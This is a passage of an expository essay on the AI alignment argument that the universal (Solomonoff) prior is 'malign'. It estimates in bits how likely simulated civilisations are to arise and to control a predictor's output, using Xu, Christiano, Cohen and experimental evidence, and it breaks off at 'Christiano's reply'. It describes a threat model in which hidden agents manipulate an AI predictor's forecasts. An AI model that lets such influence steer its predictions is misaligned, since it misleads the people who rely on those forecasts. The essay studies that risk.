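# The probability, under a universal prior, of simulated civilisations whose values differ from ours

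## The universal prior and the question about simulated civilisations

The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior after Ray Solomonoff, is a probability distribution over sequences of symbols, usually 0s and 1s. It assigns some probability to every sequence that a computer program can produce, and far more to a sequence with a short program than to one with only long programs. Someone who has seen the beginning of a sequence can use the prior to work out how likely each continuation is.

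Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, recount a conversation at the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, one of the organisers, thought that every mathematical problem amounted to finding an input from which a given machine computes a desired output. Solomonoff offered the counterexample of predicting how a sequence continues from its start. McCarthy then wondered whether, if a machine printed the start and kept printing, the rest of its output might be a reasonable guess. The idea went no further at the time. Solomonoff published a first version of the theory in a technical report in November 1960 and a fuller one in 1964.

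A distribution over all programs includes programs that simulate whole physical worlds, and intelligent life could arise in some of those worlds. In a 2016 post called *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that such beings might work out that their world's output affects somebody else's predictions and shape that output to suit themselves. How seriously to take this depends on how much of the prior's weight lies with such worlds, and on what their inhabitants could do and would want.

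### Machines, programs and description length

Alan Turing introduced his machine in 1936 to formalise what it means to follow a fixed procedure. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes the machine as having a tape of unlimited length, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the symbol under the head and the machine's internal state determine which rule applies. The rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. The machine is simple, but nobody has found a fixed procedure that a person could carry out and no Turing machine could.

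Some Turing machines, called universal machines, can imitate all the others. If the input to a universal machine begins with another machine's coded table of rules, it behaves from then on as that machine would. The coded input is a program, and an ordinary computer is a universal machine except that its memory is limited. The universal prior is defined using one chosen universal machine, called the reference machine. It reads its program from one tape, computes on others and writes its results on an output tape that it can never erase, and the program need not ever stop. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* compares the output to a history that appears frame by frame, in which past frames never change.

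The description length of a thing is the number of bits needed to specify it to the reference machine. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand 9s with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the 9s, but the random digits have no description much shorter than the digits themselves, which take about 3,300 bits to write out. Neth (2022) stresses in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that description lengths, and so the resulting predictions, depend on the reference machine. For any two machines, though, the lengths differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever is being described.

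### The formula

Let U be the reference machine and x a finite string of bits. The universal prior gives x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over all minimal programs p for which the output of U begins with x.

A program is "minimal" if cutting any bits off its end would stop it from printing x. Without this condition, the sum would repeatedly count the same program with useless padding added. Each extra bit of length halves a program's contribution, so a program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much.

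The sum can also be read as a probability. Suppose we toss a fair coin for every bit on the input tape and let the machine run. The chance that the first ten tosses spell out a particular ten-bit program is 2^(−10), and M(x) is the chance that the machine prints something that begins with x. The tosses choose the program, which then determines the output. If a 30-bit program prints 0s for ever, a thousand 0s in a row have a probability of at least 2^(−30), and so do a million. If the tosses produced the output directly, a thousand 0s would have a probability of 2^(−1000), and earlier bits would not help us predict later ones.

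The shortest program for x makes the largest single contribution, and people often use its length as a stand-in for the whole sum. Gács and Vitányi bound the error: if the shortest program has K bits, then −log₂ M(x) lies between K − 2 log₂ K and K. For K = 1,000 the gap is about 20 bits, so the longer programs together can raise the total by at most a factor of a million. That correction is small relative to a probability of 2^(−1000), but not when two explanations of the same data differ by only a few bits.

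The probability that y comes next after x is M(xy)/M(x), which is the weight of the programs that print x and then y, divided by the weight of all programs that print x. *Realism about the external world* (2026) notes that the probability of another 1 approaches certainty as a run of 1s gets longer. Solomonoff later proved a much more general result. If the data are generated by any computable probability law, the predictions converge to that law's probabilities, and the expected squared errors have a finite sum.

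Nobody can evaluate M exactly, because some programs run for ever without printing anything, and no general method can tell them apart from programs that are merely slow. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, shows that the problem is not limited to this formula, using an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any prediction method that a computer can carry out, a computer can also generate a sequence that the method never learns, by choosing at every step a bit to which the method gives a probability of at most one half. So no computable method can learn every computable pattern, and Sterkenburg concludes that the attempt to define a universal predictor fails. The "predictor" in the question about civilisations is therefore either an idealisation or somebody using an approximation, and the civilisations would have to guess which approximation.

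### A toy example

Imagine a reference machine with only four programs that ever print anything.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output | Share before any data | Share after 01 | Share after 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 00000000… | 59% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 bits | 1/16 | 01010101… | 30% | 73% | 80% |
| C | 6 bits | 1/64 | 01011111… | 7% | 18% | 20% |
| D | 7 bits | 1/128 | 01001001… | 4% | 9% | 0 |

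The weights add up to 27/128, and each program's share is its weight divided by the total weight of the programs not yet ruled out. All four programs print a 0 first, so the first bit of data leaves the shares unchanged. The second bit is a 1, which rules out A, the program with the largest share until then. The fourth bit rules out D. M(0101) is then 10/128 and M(01010) is 8/128, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 8/10.

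B remains four times as probable as C throughout, solely because C is two bits longer. Data can only eliminate programs, so it cannot change the relative probability of two programs that have both predicted it correctly. C matches B for the first four bits and differs only after that. A real universal prior contains an enormous number of programs like C, most of which need extra bits to specify an arbitrary exception to the pattern. If the program simulates a civilisation, the exception can require no extra bits, because the inhabitants decide when to depart from the pattern and the programmer does not have to specify it.

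### The camera and its ordinary explanation

In his post, Christiano considers a case in which someone builds a camera for an AI system, records its output, conditions the universal prior on the recorded bits, and uses the resulting forecasts to make economically significant decisions. The question is which programs would output those bits.

One of them simulates the world in which the camera stands and reads off its signal. This is the ordinary explanation of the data, which some writers call the intended generator or intended model. The first part of its program gives the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe. The second is a reading rule, which specifies what feature of the simulated world goes onto the output tape, when the output starts, and how it is encoded. The reading rule may well be the longer part. A camera has no special status in fundamental physics, so the rule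 has to find one planet among a vast number, find one device on it, follow that device as it moves through space, and turn the state of its sensor into 0s and 1s. Christiano judged the total length to be reasonably large, though much smaller than anything that existing compression software could achieve.

A program's weight under the universal prior depends on its length, not its running time. A program that simulates a whole universe for the sake of one camera therefore loses no weight for the extra computation, and it may be shorter than a program for just the room. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the best-known exposition of Christiano's argument, considers the same choice for a program that predicts what a person will type next. The program could simulate the person and their immediate surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from the beginning of time. The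 last option takes incomparably more computation, but this does not reduce its weight under the prior.

A program that starts with the whole universe has a good chance of being shorter than one that starts with a single room. An ordinary room holds something like 10^27 molecules of air, and no short formula gives their positions at a given moment or describes the furniture, the people, or the light and sound that come in from outside. A program that starts with the room has to contain all of this as data, whereas one that starts with the universe can compute the room from some equations and a simple initial state. *A Lower Bound on the Probability of Skeptical Scenarios* draws the same contrast for physics as a whole, between an extremely long program that lists where every particle is at every moment and a much shorter one that contains laws and initial conditions. Even the instruction to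 run for a very long time adds little length. The number 10^100 takes a few characters to write, whereas a random forty-digit number, though far smaller, takes about 133 bits.

A program built around the room has the advantage of already including the camera, which the universe program has to locate. A rough simulation of the room could also leave out the molecules, but its predictions would be worse, which would also reduce its probability. Xu says only that the universe program is possibly the shortest, and expects the step that picks out the typing to be very complicated.

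A fourth kind of program on Xu's list could be shorter. It simulates a different universe whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours. To show how an indirect program can be shorter than a direct one, Xu invents a programming language in which every character must be typed ten times, except inside quotation marks. The language also has a command that runs quoted text as ordinary Python, so the shortest program for nearly any task uses that command and does the task in Python. Similarly, if some other world is simple enough and its inhabitants work out what our camera sees, the shortest program for the camera's data might be one that simulates their world.

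### The question as a product

Here, a simulated world is a program that applies simple, physics-like laws to some starting state. A civilisation is a group of agents with preferences that arises inside such a world and comes to control part of it. Christiano and Xu use "consequentialists" in the same sense. The output channel is the place or feature that the reading rule reads. If a civilisation controls the output channel, the program prints whatever the civilisation chooses.

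The share of the universal prior's weight over which civilisations exert deliberate influence is then a product of three factors:

- the share of weight that belongs to worlds in which a civilisation arises;
- among those, the share in which the reading rule reads something the civilisation can control;
- among those in turn, the share in which the civilisation tries to influence the output.

Each factor is conditional on the earlier ones, so their product is exact even if the three are not independent. We still need a distribution over the values of civilisations that do exert influence, including how often those values would conflict with human ones. This distribution may differ from the one for civilisations in general, since the second and third factors may favour some kinds of civilisation over others.

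Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has proposed the name "metacosmology" for the study of such questions. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* describes it as a hypothetical field that would study which simple mathematical laws give rise to intelligent life, how goals are distributed among the resulting minds, what resources those minds would have, and how they would develop. The aim is to combine the answers into a distribution over concrete hypotheses about who might be simulating whom. The field has hardly any results so far.

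Because the factors are small and uncertain by many orders of magnitude, the literature expresses them in bits. A probability q corresponds to −log₂ q bits, so one chance in a hundred is about 7 bits, one in a thousand about 10, one in a million about 20 and one in a billion about 30. Multiplying probabilities then means adding bits, which can be compared directly with program length. Christiano uses this to argue that an improbable choice may carry only a small penalty. If a civilisation follows some odd strategy with probability one in a thousand, the penalty is only ten bits.

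Suppose, for illustration, that civilisations arise in a thousandth of the prior's weight, that one in a million of those could control the output, and that one in a hundred of those would try. These fractions correspond to about 10, 20 and 7 bits. The total is about 37 bits, or one part in a hundred billion of the prior's weight. This looks negligible by itself, but whether it is depends on what one compares it with.

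### Before and after the data

There are two ways to draw a world from the universal prior, and they give very different answers. The first is to fill the input tape with random bits by tossing coins, then run the result as a program. Rathmanner and Hutter remark that the vast majority of bit strings produce nothing useful or meaningful when run this way, so this method would rarely produce a civilisation that is using its output channel. The illustration's figure of one in a hundred billion applies to this method.

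A predictor with a camera draws in the second way, from only the programs that have reproduced every recorded bit. This rules out programs that print nothing, or 0s for ever, just as it ruled out program A in the toy example. So we now compare the 37 bits with the ordinary explanation, which is itself long and improbable, rather than with the whole prior.

The explanation must also specify that the civilisation printed this camera's data and not some other stream, which takes more bits. If the civilisation divides its efforts evenly among 2^40 streams (roughly a trillion), picking out the camera's adds 40 bits and brings the total to 77. If the ordinary explanation takes 80 bits, the civilisation explanation is 3 bits shorter and is favoured by eight to one; if the ordinary explanation takes 70, the civilisation explanation is 7 bits longer and the odds are 128 to one against it. Unpredictable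 noise in the camera's signal adds the same number of bits to both explanations, so it doesn't affect the odds. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones to within ten bits. A civilisation could also reduce the 40 bits by imitating only streams that matter for important decisions, made by predictors whose version of the prior favours its world. This reduction is known in the literature as the anthropic update.

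Xu gives a broader argument for why conditioning helps the civilisations. The data behind an important decision would reveal, among other things, that somebody is using the universal prior, that the decision matters, and which reference machine is in use. Xu estimates the size of these data at a million bytes or more and infers that every surviving program must be at least that long. The 10 to 1,000 bytes that Xu allows for a world with a civilisation would be negligible by comparison. The inference does not hold, because it treats the size of the data as their description length. A far shorter program can produce a million bytes of observations, and if the ordinary explanation is right, one does, apart from noise. Xu admits to some "cart-horse issues" with the estimate. It is still true that the description length of a civilisation should be compared with that of its best rival, not with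 zero.

The same distinction applies to values. A civilisation picked at random from the worlds in the prior has whatever values evolution and history tend to produce in simple worlds. But some programs still fit a camera's data because a civilisation inside them has been imitating that data. A civilisation picked from those programs has found an output channel, cared enough to use it and taken an interest in that camera.

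## How often simulated worlds produce civilisations

Christiano argued that a program needs very few bits to produce a civilisation, because it can specify a huge world with simple laws, start it in a simple state and run it for a very long time. Christiano thought it quite likely that life with preferences would appear somewhere in such a world and, if conditions were hospitable, gradually spread to control most of it. Xu agrees, arguing that evolution is a simple mathematical regularity that should appear in many worlds. Natural selection needs only things that copy themselves, with inherited differences that affect how well they copy. Nearly all agents with preferences have a reason to expand, because more resources help with almost any goal.

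The length of a program that simulates a world depends almost entirely on the world's laws and starting state, because running the simulation for longer adds almost nothing to the program. If L bits can specify even one combination of laws and starting state that produces a civilisation, then worlds with civilisations have at least 2^(−L) of the prior's total weight. Finding many worlds without civilisations would not establish a maximum, because other laws might still produce civilisations. In the discussion under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, one reviewer called the number of civilisations among programs of a given length a central question and asked for at least an attempt at a numerical estimate.

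### Xu's byte count

Xu's post makes a rough attempt at an estimate, based on Conway's Game of Life. The game is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that are each in one of a few states and all update together according to their neighbours' states. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are.

| Part of the program | Xu's figure | In bits | Basis |
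|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Game of Life | 4 to 6 bytes | 32 to 48 | The shortest program Xu found in any language |
| Starting pattern | 8 bytes | 64 | A guess that some pattern in an 8-by-8 box leads to intelligent life |
| Reading rule | at most 2 bytes | 16 | A guess |
| Total | about 16 bytes | about 128 | |

Xu then widens the estimate of the total to between 10 and 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits. Excluding the reading rule, which is part of the output-channel question, the world accounts for 96 to 112 bits of the central estimate.

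Only the figure for the rules comes from actual programs, and it depends heavily on the programming language. Xu lists Game of Life programs of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, and reports a friend's opinion that the shortest contains about 4 bytes of information. The gap between 6 and 96 bytes is 720 bits, which changes the weight by a factor of 2^720. Xu justifies using the shortest program by the anthropic update, but this helps only with predictors whose reference machine gives the civilisation's world a short program. A language that expresses the Game of Life in six bytes must already contain powerful operations, and defining them on a more basic machine would lengthen the program.

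The estimate for the starting pattern is much weaker. An 8-by-8 box has 2^64 possible patterns, about 18 billion billion, and Xu's figure requires that at least one of them lead to intelligent life. Xu notes in support that a pattern with only ten live cells can grow for ever, and that a twelve-cell pattern copies itself in HighLife, a variant of the game. Neither fact is evidence of evolution. A pattern can grow for ever by repeatedly sending out the same debris, and a replicator that makes only exact copies produces no variation for natural selection to act on. If the smallest suitable pattern needed a 30-by-30 box, specifying it could take 900 bits instead of 64.

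The need for a suitable starting state could also barely reduce the weight of simulated civilisations. The program can copy its remaining input onto the grid as a random starting state, reading more bits as the simulated region grows. The universal prior adds up the weight of all programs, so it counts every filling of the grid, and the penalty in bits is −log₂ of the share of fillings that lead to a civilisation. On an unbounded random grid every finite pattern occurs somewhere, so if one of them can survive among random neighbours and lead to a civilisation, that share may be close to one.

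### What the smallest machines do

Christiano guessed, more boldly than Xu, that Turing machines with only two to four states can probably implement rich physical worlds hospitable to life. A machine with n states and s symbols has n × s entries in its table of rules, and each entry is either undefined or one of 2 × n × s possible instructions. With two symbols, there are about 2^13 possible tables for two states and 2^33 for four. Under Christiano's guess, specifying such a two-symbol machine would therefore take about 13 to 33 bits, plus the bits needed for the reference machine to interpret the table.

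We know a great deal about machines of this size because of work on the Busy Beaver problem, which Tibor Radó posed in 1962. The problem is to find the most steps that a machine with a given number of states can take before it halts, if it starts on a tape of 0s. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that the answer for five states and two symbols is 47,176,870, using a program that checks every step of the argument. They had to determine whether each machine ever halts, but they needed to examine only 181,385,789 of the 16.7 trillion possible tables, because many tables differ only in the names of their states or in instructions that the machine never reaches.

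Most of these machines behave monotonously. Blanchard and colleagues estimate that about 80% end up repeating one pattern for ever while drifting along the tape. Others bounce between the ends of a growing region, count in some number base or draw fractals. General methods failed on only 13 machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, runs chaotically for more than 10^51 steps and then settles into a cycle of about 8.5 billion steps. The general methods dealt with every four-state machine, and none that halts takes more than 107 steps. None of the families in the catalogue resembles a physical world with many interacting parts. So for one tape, two symbols and a blank start, Christiano's guess is probably wrong.

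Blanchard and colleagues left out of the catalogue any machine that uses every entry in its table, because a machine with no undefined entry obviously runs for ever. But a world need not halt, so one might look for a world among the excluded machines. Blanchard and colleagues already know that some of these have much larger loops than Skelet #1.

Extra symbols also matter. Blanchard and colleagues believe it is a hard mathematical problem to determine whether some machines with three states and three symbols, or two states and five symbols, ever halt. They believe the same of some machines with six states and two symbols. One of these, Antihydra, repeatedly multiplies a number by roughly 3/2 and halts if the odd results ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. As of 2025, nobody had proved that this never happens. Hard-to-predict behaviour is not necessarily rich, however. Antihydra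 tracks only a growing number and a running count, which leaves no room for life.

The blank tape is a more serious limitation. Starting from one shows only what a table of rules can generate from nothing, whereas a program in the universal prior can supply a starting state. In *Small weakly universal Turing machines*, Neary and Woods (2007) constructed universal machines with two states and four symbols, three states and three symbols, and six states and two symbols. These machines are "weakly" universal because the tape on either side of the input must hold an endlessly repeated pattern instead of blanks. General methods were enough to determine whether each two-state, four-symbol machine that Blanchard and colleagues examined would halt when started on a blank tape, but with the right tape, a machine of that size can carry out any computation, including a simulation of our world.

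The reference machine has several tapes, and universal machines with several tapes can be even smaller. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, a survey by Neary and Woods (2011), describes one with four tapes, two symbols and a single state. It also reports proofs that no machine with two symbols and two or three states is universal, provided that one entry in the table is reserved for halting. These proofs may not apply to the smallest weakly universal machines, which never halt. No one yet knows whether a universal machine with five states and two symbols exists.

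Two to four states are therefore enough for a world that can contain anything, given the right input. But the bits needed to specify that input also add to the world's complexity. A universal machine that needs a million carefully chosen bits before it contains life is no simpler than a complicated law of physics. Universality is not enough for Christiano's guess, which also requires ordinary random input to lead to life under such simple rules.

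### Laws under which nothing can replicate

The small weakly universal machines all work by simulating Rule 110, a cellular automaton with a single row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Those three colours can combine in eight ways, so eight bits specify the rule. If universality guaranteed self-replication, Rule 110 would be a very simple candidate for a world with life.

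Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) proved in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* that a system can be capable of any computation without supporting self-replication. They designed a one-dimensional automaton in which moving "heads" each behave like a Turing machine and can carry out any computation. Every head marks the cells it crosses, and it halts as soon as it comes next to another head or reaches a cell that another head has marked. No head can pass information to another, so a pattern cannot build working copies of itself elsewhere. The automaton fails even a lenient test for self-replication, which requires only a bounded pattern that changes over at least two time steps and can produce any number of copies that behave in the same way.

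A stronger kind of universality does guarantee replication. An automaton has it if it can reproduce the behaviour of every other automaton of the same dimension, with each small region of the simulating automaton representing a small region of the simulated one. Cotler and colleagues proved that all such automata, including the Game of Life, support self-replicating patterns. The question is still open for Rule 110.

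A head in the barren automaton could still run the Game of Life as software, and creatures might evolve inside that. But the starting state would have to contain the code for the Game of Life, and a program that ran the Game of Life directly would be shorter. Laws like the barren automaton's are therefore unlikely to add much to the weight of worlds with civilisations.

### Replicators from random programs

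Where laws do permit replication, experiments can measure how easily it starts. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a computer's memory with 2^17 random 64-byte programs in BFF, a language of ten instructions that lets programs overwrite themselves and each other. In every round, or epoch, the system paired the programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result for a limited time and split it again. The researchers set no goal and gave no rewards. They detected replicators indirectly, by measuring how far a compression program could shrink the memory's contents, which become repetitive once copies spread.

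Replicators took over within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. Control runs tested where they came from. Replicators already present among the initial random programs would have had time to spread within 128 epochs, but replicators took over that quickly in only 3 of 1,000 short runs. When the researchers planted one hand-written replicator, it took over in 22% of short runs, so about four in five replicators die out early. With no mutation and a fixed schedule of pairings, replicators still took over in about half of the runs, so mutation is unnecessary. The researchers concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

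Some of the same researchers later qualified this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that runs a program against a series of random partners and checks whether its descendants still work after five generations, which let them count replicators that appeared and died out. On average, the first replicator appeared after 5 million programs in the interacting soup and after 29 million when programs were generated at random. But when the researchers sampled useful instructions more often, random generation produced a replicator after fewer programs than the soup did, and the best version needed only 94,000. Programs must interact for a replicator to spread, but interaction is not an especially good way of finding one.

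For the universal prior, these figures are more useful than the share of runs. One random program in 29 million is a replicator, which corresponds to about 25 bits. This is far less than the program's full length of 512 bits because most of its bytes can take any value. A soup of 2^17 programs has about one chance in 220 of containing a replicator at the start, which fits with the rarity of takeovers in the short runs. The tuned distribution reduces the 25 bits to 16 or 17 by changing which programs are likely, much as a change of reference machine would.

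BFF favours replicators, since two of its ten instructions copy a byte from one place to another. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that replicators appeared even faster in a version of the language Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, and took over in nearly all of 1,000 runs within 1,000 epochs. Replicators never appeared in SUBLEQ, a universal language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and then jumps. The shortest replicator the researchers could write in it was 60 bytes long. They designed a variant in which 25 bytes were enough, but billions of executions still produced none. Planted replicators often took over the soup in both SUBLEQ and the variant, so the rules allow replication and the obstacle is the length of the first replicator. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, one random 25-byte program in 2^200 would replicate.

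A program in the prior would also have to specify the rules of these soups, which would take far more than 25 bits. People chose the instructions, the length of the soup's programs and how those programs interact, and some choices produced no replicators. For example, when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues moved their Forth instructions from separate programs to one long tape, no replicators appeared until they changed the instruction set.

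### From replicators to civilisations

A replicator that copies itself perfectly and fills the available space cannot evolve further. Biologists and computer scientists call evolution open-ended when a population never stops producing new kinds of organism and new abilities. The 2024 replicators kept changing and competing, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues noted that those in the long-tape experiments tended to remain broadly similar.

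In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) tested whether replicators could acquire a function. They used 2^19 random programs of 32 bytes, written in the machine code of the Z80, a simple microprocessor. Each program belonged to one of 32 niches, each with its own polynomial to evaluate. A program that gave correct answers was more likely to meet a partner but received no help with copying itself.

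Over a million epochs, replication and arithmetic evolved together from random bytes. The earliest successful replicators used their entire length to copy themselves, and as they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. A later kind needed only a few bytes for copying, which left room for arithmetic. Solving the harder polynomials depended on how the niches were arranged. Populations that worked on a single complex task in isolation consistently failed, even with rewards for partial progress. Populations succeeded when 5% of pairings drew a partner from the whole population, which let solutions to easy tasks spread and serve as a basis for harder ones.

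The experiment started with random bytes and produced short programs that evaluate cubic polynomials, with tasks, rewards and niches supplied from outside. A simulated world would have to generate its own problems, from competition, climate or geography. To produce a civilisation, it would also need to develop multi-part organisms, nervous systems or some equivalent, general intelligence and cumulative culture. No experiment has produced any of these from a random start, so the only evidence about how hard they are to produce comes from Earth.

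### Evidence from Earth

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans appeared late in the period when Earth can support life. We appeared about four and a half billion years after Earth formed, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in another billion or so. The pace of evolution has no obvious connection with the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to find ourselves early in the Sun's life. If it usually took far longer than any star allows, it would evolve on very few planets, and on most of those it would evolve late, as it did on Earth.

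Carter's paper also introduced what is now called the hard-steps model. In this model, evolution has to pass through n improbable steps in order, and the expected wait for each, τ, is much longer than the time T that the planet stays habitable. The chance that all n steps happen in time is roughly (T/τ)^n / n!. With five steps, a habitable period of 5 billion years and an expected wait of 100 billion years for each step, the chance is about one in 400 million, or 29 bits per planet.

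Mills and colleagues disputed the model in a 2025 reassessment. They proposed that life advanced more or less when conditions allowed, and that humans could not have appeared much earlier because Earth's surface, and its oxygen supply in particular, was not yet suitable. A step that seems to have happened only once also need not be improbable, because other lineages that took it may have died out without trace, or the first to succeed may have prevented others from following. The chance per planet could then be far higher than Carter supposed.

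Estimates of how often life begins are even less certain. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in 2018 that, given current knowledge, the rate at which life begins on suitable planets is uncertain by many tens of orders of magnitude. They concluded that we could well be alone in the observable universe, even if a calculation with average values predicts many civilisations.

Physicists have also asked how much the constants of nature could change before life became impossible. The best-known example is the cosmological constant, which drives the accelerating expansion of space and is about 10^120 times smaller than a simple estimate from particle physics. A program that set the constant at random would need about 400 bits to hit so narrow a range. But a program can set it to exactly zero in a few bits, and galaxies would form in that universe too. The number of bits needed for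 fine-tuning therefore depends on whether any value with a short description falls within the range that permits life. For other constants, that range may be wide. In a 2019 review, the astrophysicist Fred Adams concluded that some of them could change by orders of magnitude without ruling out working stars.

### Rare on each planet, certain somewhere

Most of this uncertainty has little effect on the universal prior. If a civilisation arises at each of N separate sites with probability p, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to 1 once N is several times larger than 1/p. With Carter-style odds of one in 400 million, a galaxy of 100 billion suitable planets would have about 250 civilisations. If p were 10^(−100), the observable universe would almost certainly contain none but ours. However, a program needs almost no extra length to simulate a far larger world. A range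 of a hundred orders of magnitude in the probability of life arising makes a difference of 332 bits for a program that simulates one planet, but almost none for a program that simulates without limit. The civilisation may then be very far away or arise very late, which could make it harder for a reading rule to find.

Replicators in SUBLEQ are too rare to turn up in any laboratory experiment, but a large enough soup would contain some. If one program in 2^200 is a replicator, a soup of 2^210 programs would start with about a thousand of them, and some would probably spread.

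More space and time make a civilisation more likely only if the sites differ from one another and new configurations keep appearing. A world that falls into a cycle, as most of the five-state machines do, goes through a limited number of configurations and then repeats them. In a world that runs down, where every star burns out and nothing replaces it, extra time eventually stops helping, so only greater size can. In a world that starts from a tiny seed, all the variety has to come from its laws.

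If the laws rule out evolution, p is zero at any N, so running the program longer does not help. The relevant frequency is therefore the share of simple laws that permit evolution, not the share of planets with life. Even a low share would add little to the program's length. If one law in a million permitted evolution, specifying a suitable one would take about 20 extra bits. The addition would be large only if suitable laws are much longer than barren ones, for instance because chemistry needs many kinds of particle with carefully matched properties.

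### The range of estimates

Estimates for a world that produces a civilisation range from a few tens of bits to several thousand, and each depends on an untested assumption.

| Cost of the world | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|
| 20 to 50 bits | Some law about as short as the table of a small universal machine permits evolution, and a random start is enough |
| 96 to 112 bits | The Game of Life takes 4 to 6 bytes on the reference machine, and some 8-by-8 pattern in it leads to a civilisation |
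| 770 to 830 bits | The Game of Life takes 96 bytes, with either a random start or an 8-by-8 pattern |
| Up to 8,000 bits, or more | Evolution to intelligence needs laws about as elaborate as those of our own physics |

Christiano's estimates belong in the first row, and so, roughly, does Cohen's figure of 18 bits for the emergence of civilisations. No one has shown a law of that length in which anything evolves, and the blank-tape results and Rule 110 give reason to be cautious about the very shortest laws. The two middle rows have the advantage of a known law that supports replicators, but no one has seen a civilisation, or even open-ended evolution, arise in the Game of Life. If the reference machine resembles an ordinary programming language, with no special provision for cellular automata, several hundred bits is a more reasonable guess than twenty.

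The last row has the best evidence behind it, because our own world did produce a civilisation. If a computer program can reproduce our physics, the length of its laws and starting state is an upper limit for the simplest world with a civilisation. Nobody knows that length, because physics has no complete theory yet. The ordinary explanation of a camera's data must also include our world's laws and starting state in full, however long they are, so a civilisation in a simpler world would start with an advantage equal to the difference in length.

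## Whether a civilisation can reach the simulation's output and input

A civilisation inside a simulated world can influence a prediction only if the reading rule draws on something the civilisation controls. Christiano thought that such a rule would add very little to the length of the program. In 2021 Michael Cohen, another AI safety researcher, objected that inhabitants could hardly influence their world's output, and the two debated this. Their dispute starts from how the machine's tapes are laid out.

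### The tapes

The reference machine reads its program from an input tape, computes on one or more work tapes and writes its results on an output tape. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) gives the usual definition, in which the input and output heads move in only one direction, so the machine can't reread its input or revise its output. At each step, the machine's state and the symbols under its input and work heads determine which rule it follows. The rule specifies, among other things, whether to add a 0 or a 1 to the output.

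When a program simulates a world, the machine first copies the laws, the starting state and the reading rule from the input tape to the work tapes. It then updates the world one tick at a time. After each tick, it checks whether the reading rule requires an output bit. If so, it computes the bit from the world's current state and writes it on the output tape. The machine may also keep reading the input tape, whose random bits would look to the inhabitants like chance events in their physics.

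The symbols on the output tape have no effect on any later step, so the simulated world would unfold in the same way without the tape. The inhabitants therefore can't find out by experiment what their world has printed, or even whether it prints anything. A program could keep a copy of the output on a work tape, but nothing would mark it as a copy.

### What a reading rule specifies

A reading rule has to specify a place or feature, a start time, an interval between readings, and a code that turns what it finds into 0s and 1s. In the Game of Life examples from *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the rule might read one cell at regular intervals, check whether a pattern is present in a region, or report whether the number of live cells is odd or even. An example for our own world checks every hour from the year 2100 whether there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon, and prints a 1 if there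 is and a 0 otherwise. We could control that output by moving iron, but a program would need a great many bits to define the Moon, iron and the calendar, so the rule has very little weight.

The number of bits each part needs depends on how many alternatives are equally easy to describe. The rule needs log₂ N bits to pick one of N options when nothing distinguishes them. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres, so picking out one cubic metre by its number on a list takes about 268 bits. Picking out a cube ten micrometres across, about the size of a large pixel on a camera's sensor, takes 50 more. The universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old, so a start time to the nearest second takes 59 bits. Landmarks can reduce these figures. The centre of a grid, the first tick and an interval of one tick take almost no bits. The simplest code prints a 1 for a live cell and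 a 0 for a dead one, and the reverse code is about as short, so choosing between them takes one bit.

### Cohen's objection

Cohen's main point was that the instructions for the output are independent of the instructions that run the world. A machine with two work tapes, one input tape and ten states has a table of 80 entries, one for each combination of three binary symbols and a state. Each entry can write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing. Inhabitants who knew everything about how their world runs would still face 3^80 equally weighted output rules, so their chance of guessing the right one would be about one in 2^127. Even if state 7 were responsible for everything interesting in their world, it would be no more likely than any other state to write the output.

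Every rule that writes a 1 in some situation has an equally likely counterpart that writes a 0 there, so inhabitants who wanted the next bit to be a 1 would have no reason to prefer one action to another, however intelligent they were. If nothing they can observe bears on which rule is the real one, the probability that their best guess at the rule is right equals the probability of the likeliest rule.

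Cohen considered whether a program could show its inhabitants where its output comes from. A few extra states might tie the output to a conspicuous location, but the inhabitants would have no evidence that the location mattered or of how its contents became bits. They would use it correctly only if they happened to believe the truth without evidence, and a program that produced such a belief would need more bits. Cohen thought that if they assumed somebody was running their world for its predictions, they could infer only that its output had so far resembled some stream of data from a world with computers.

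Cohen also argued that controlling the output would take a lot of resources. If the inhabitants' world still has a large share of the weight after many bits of data, it must be among the simplest programs that print those data. Cohen thought a simple region of the world would be an unlikely source, because a much simpler program could print the same thing. The inhabitants should therefore expect the output to depend on the most complex features of their society, which they could not change without great effort.

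This last argument is weak, because a place can be simple to specify even when its contents are complicated. If a civilisation writes a camera's data into the central cell of its world, a simpler program without a civilisation cannot print that cell's contents.

### Christiano's reply

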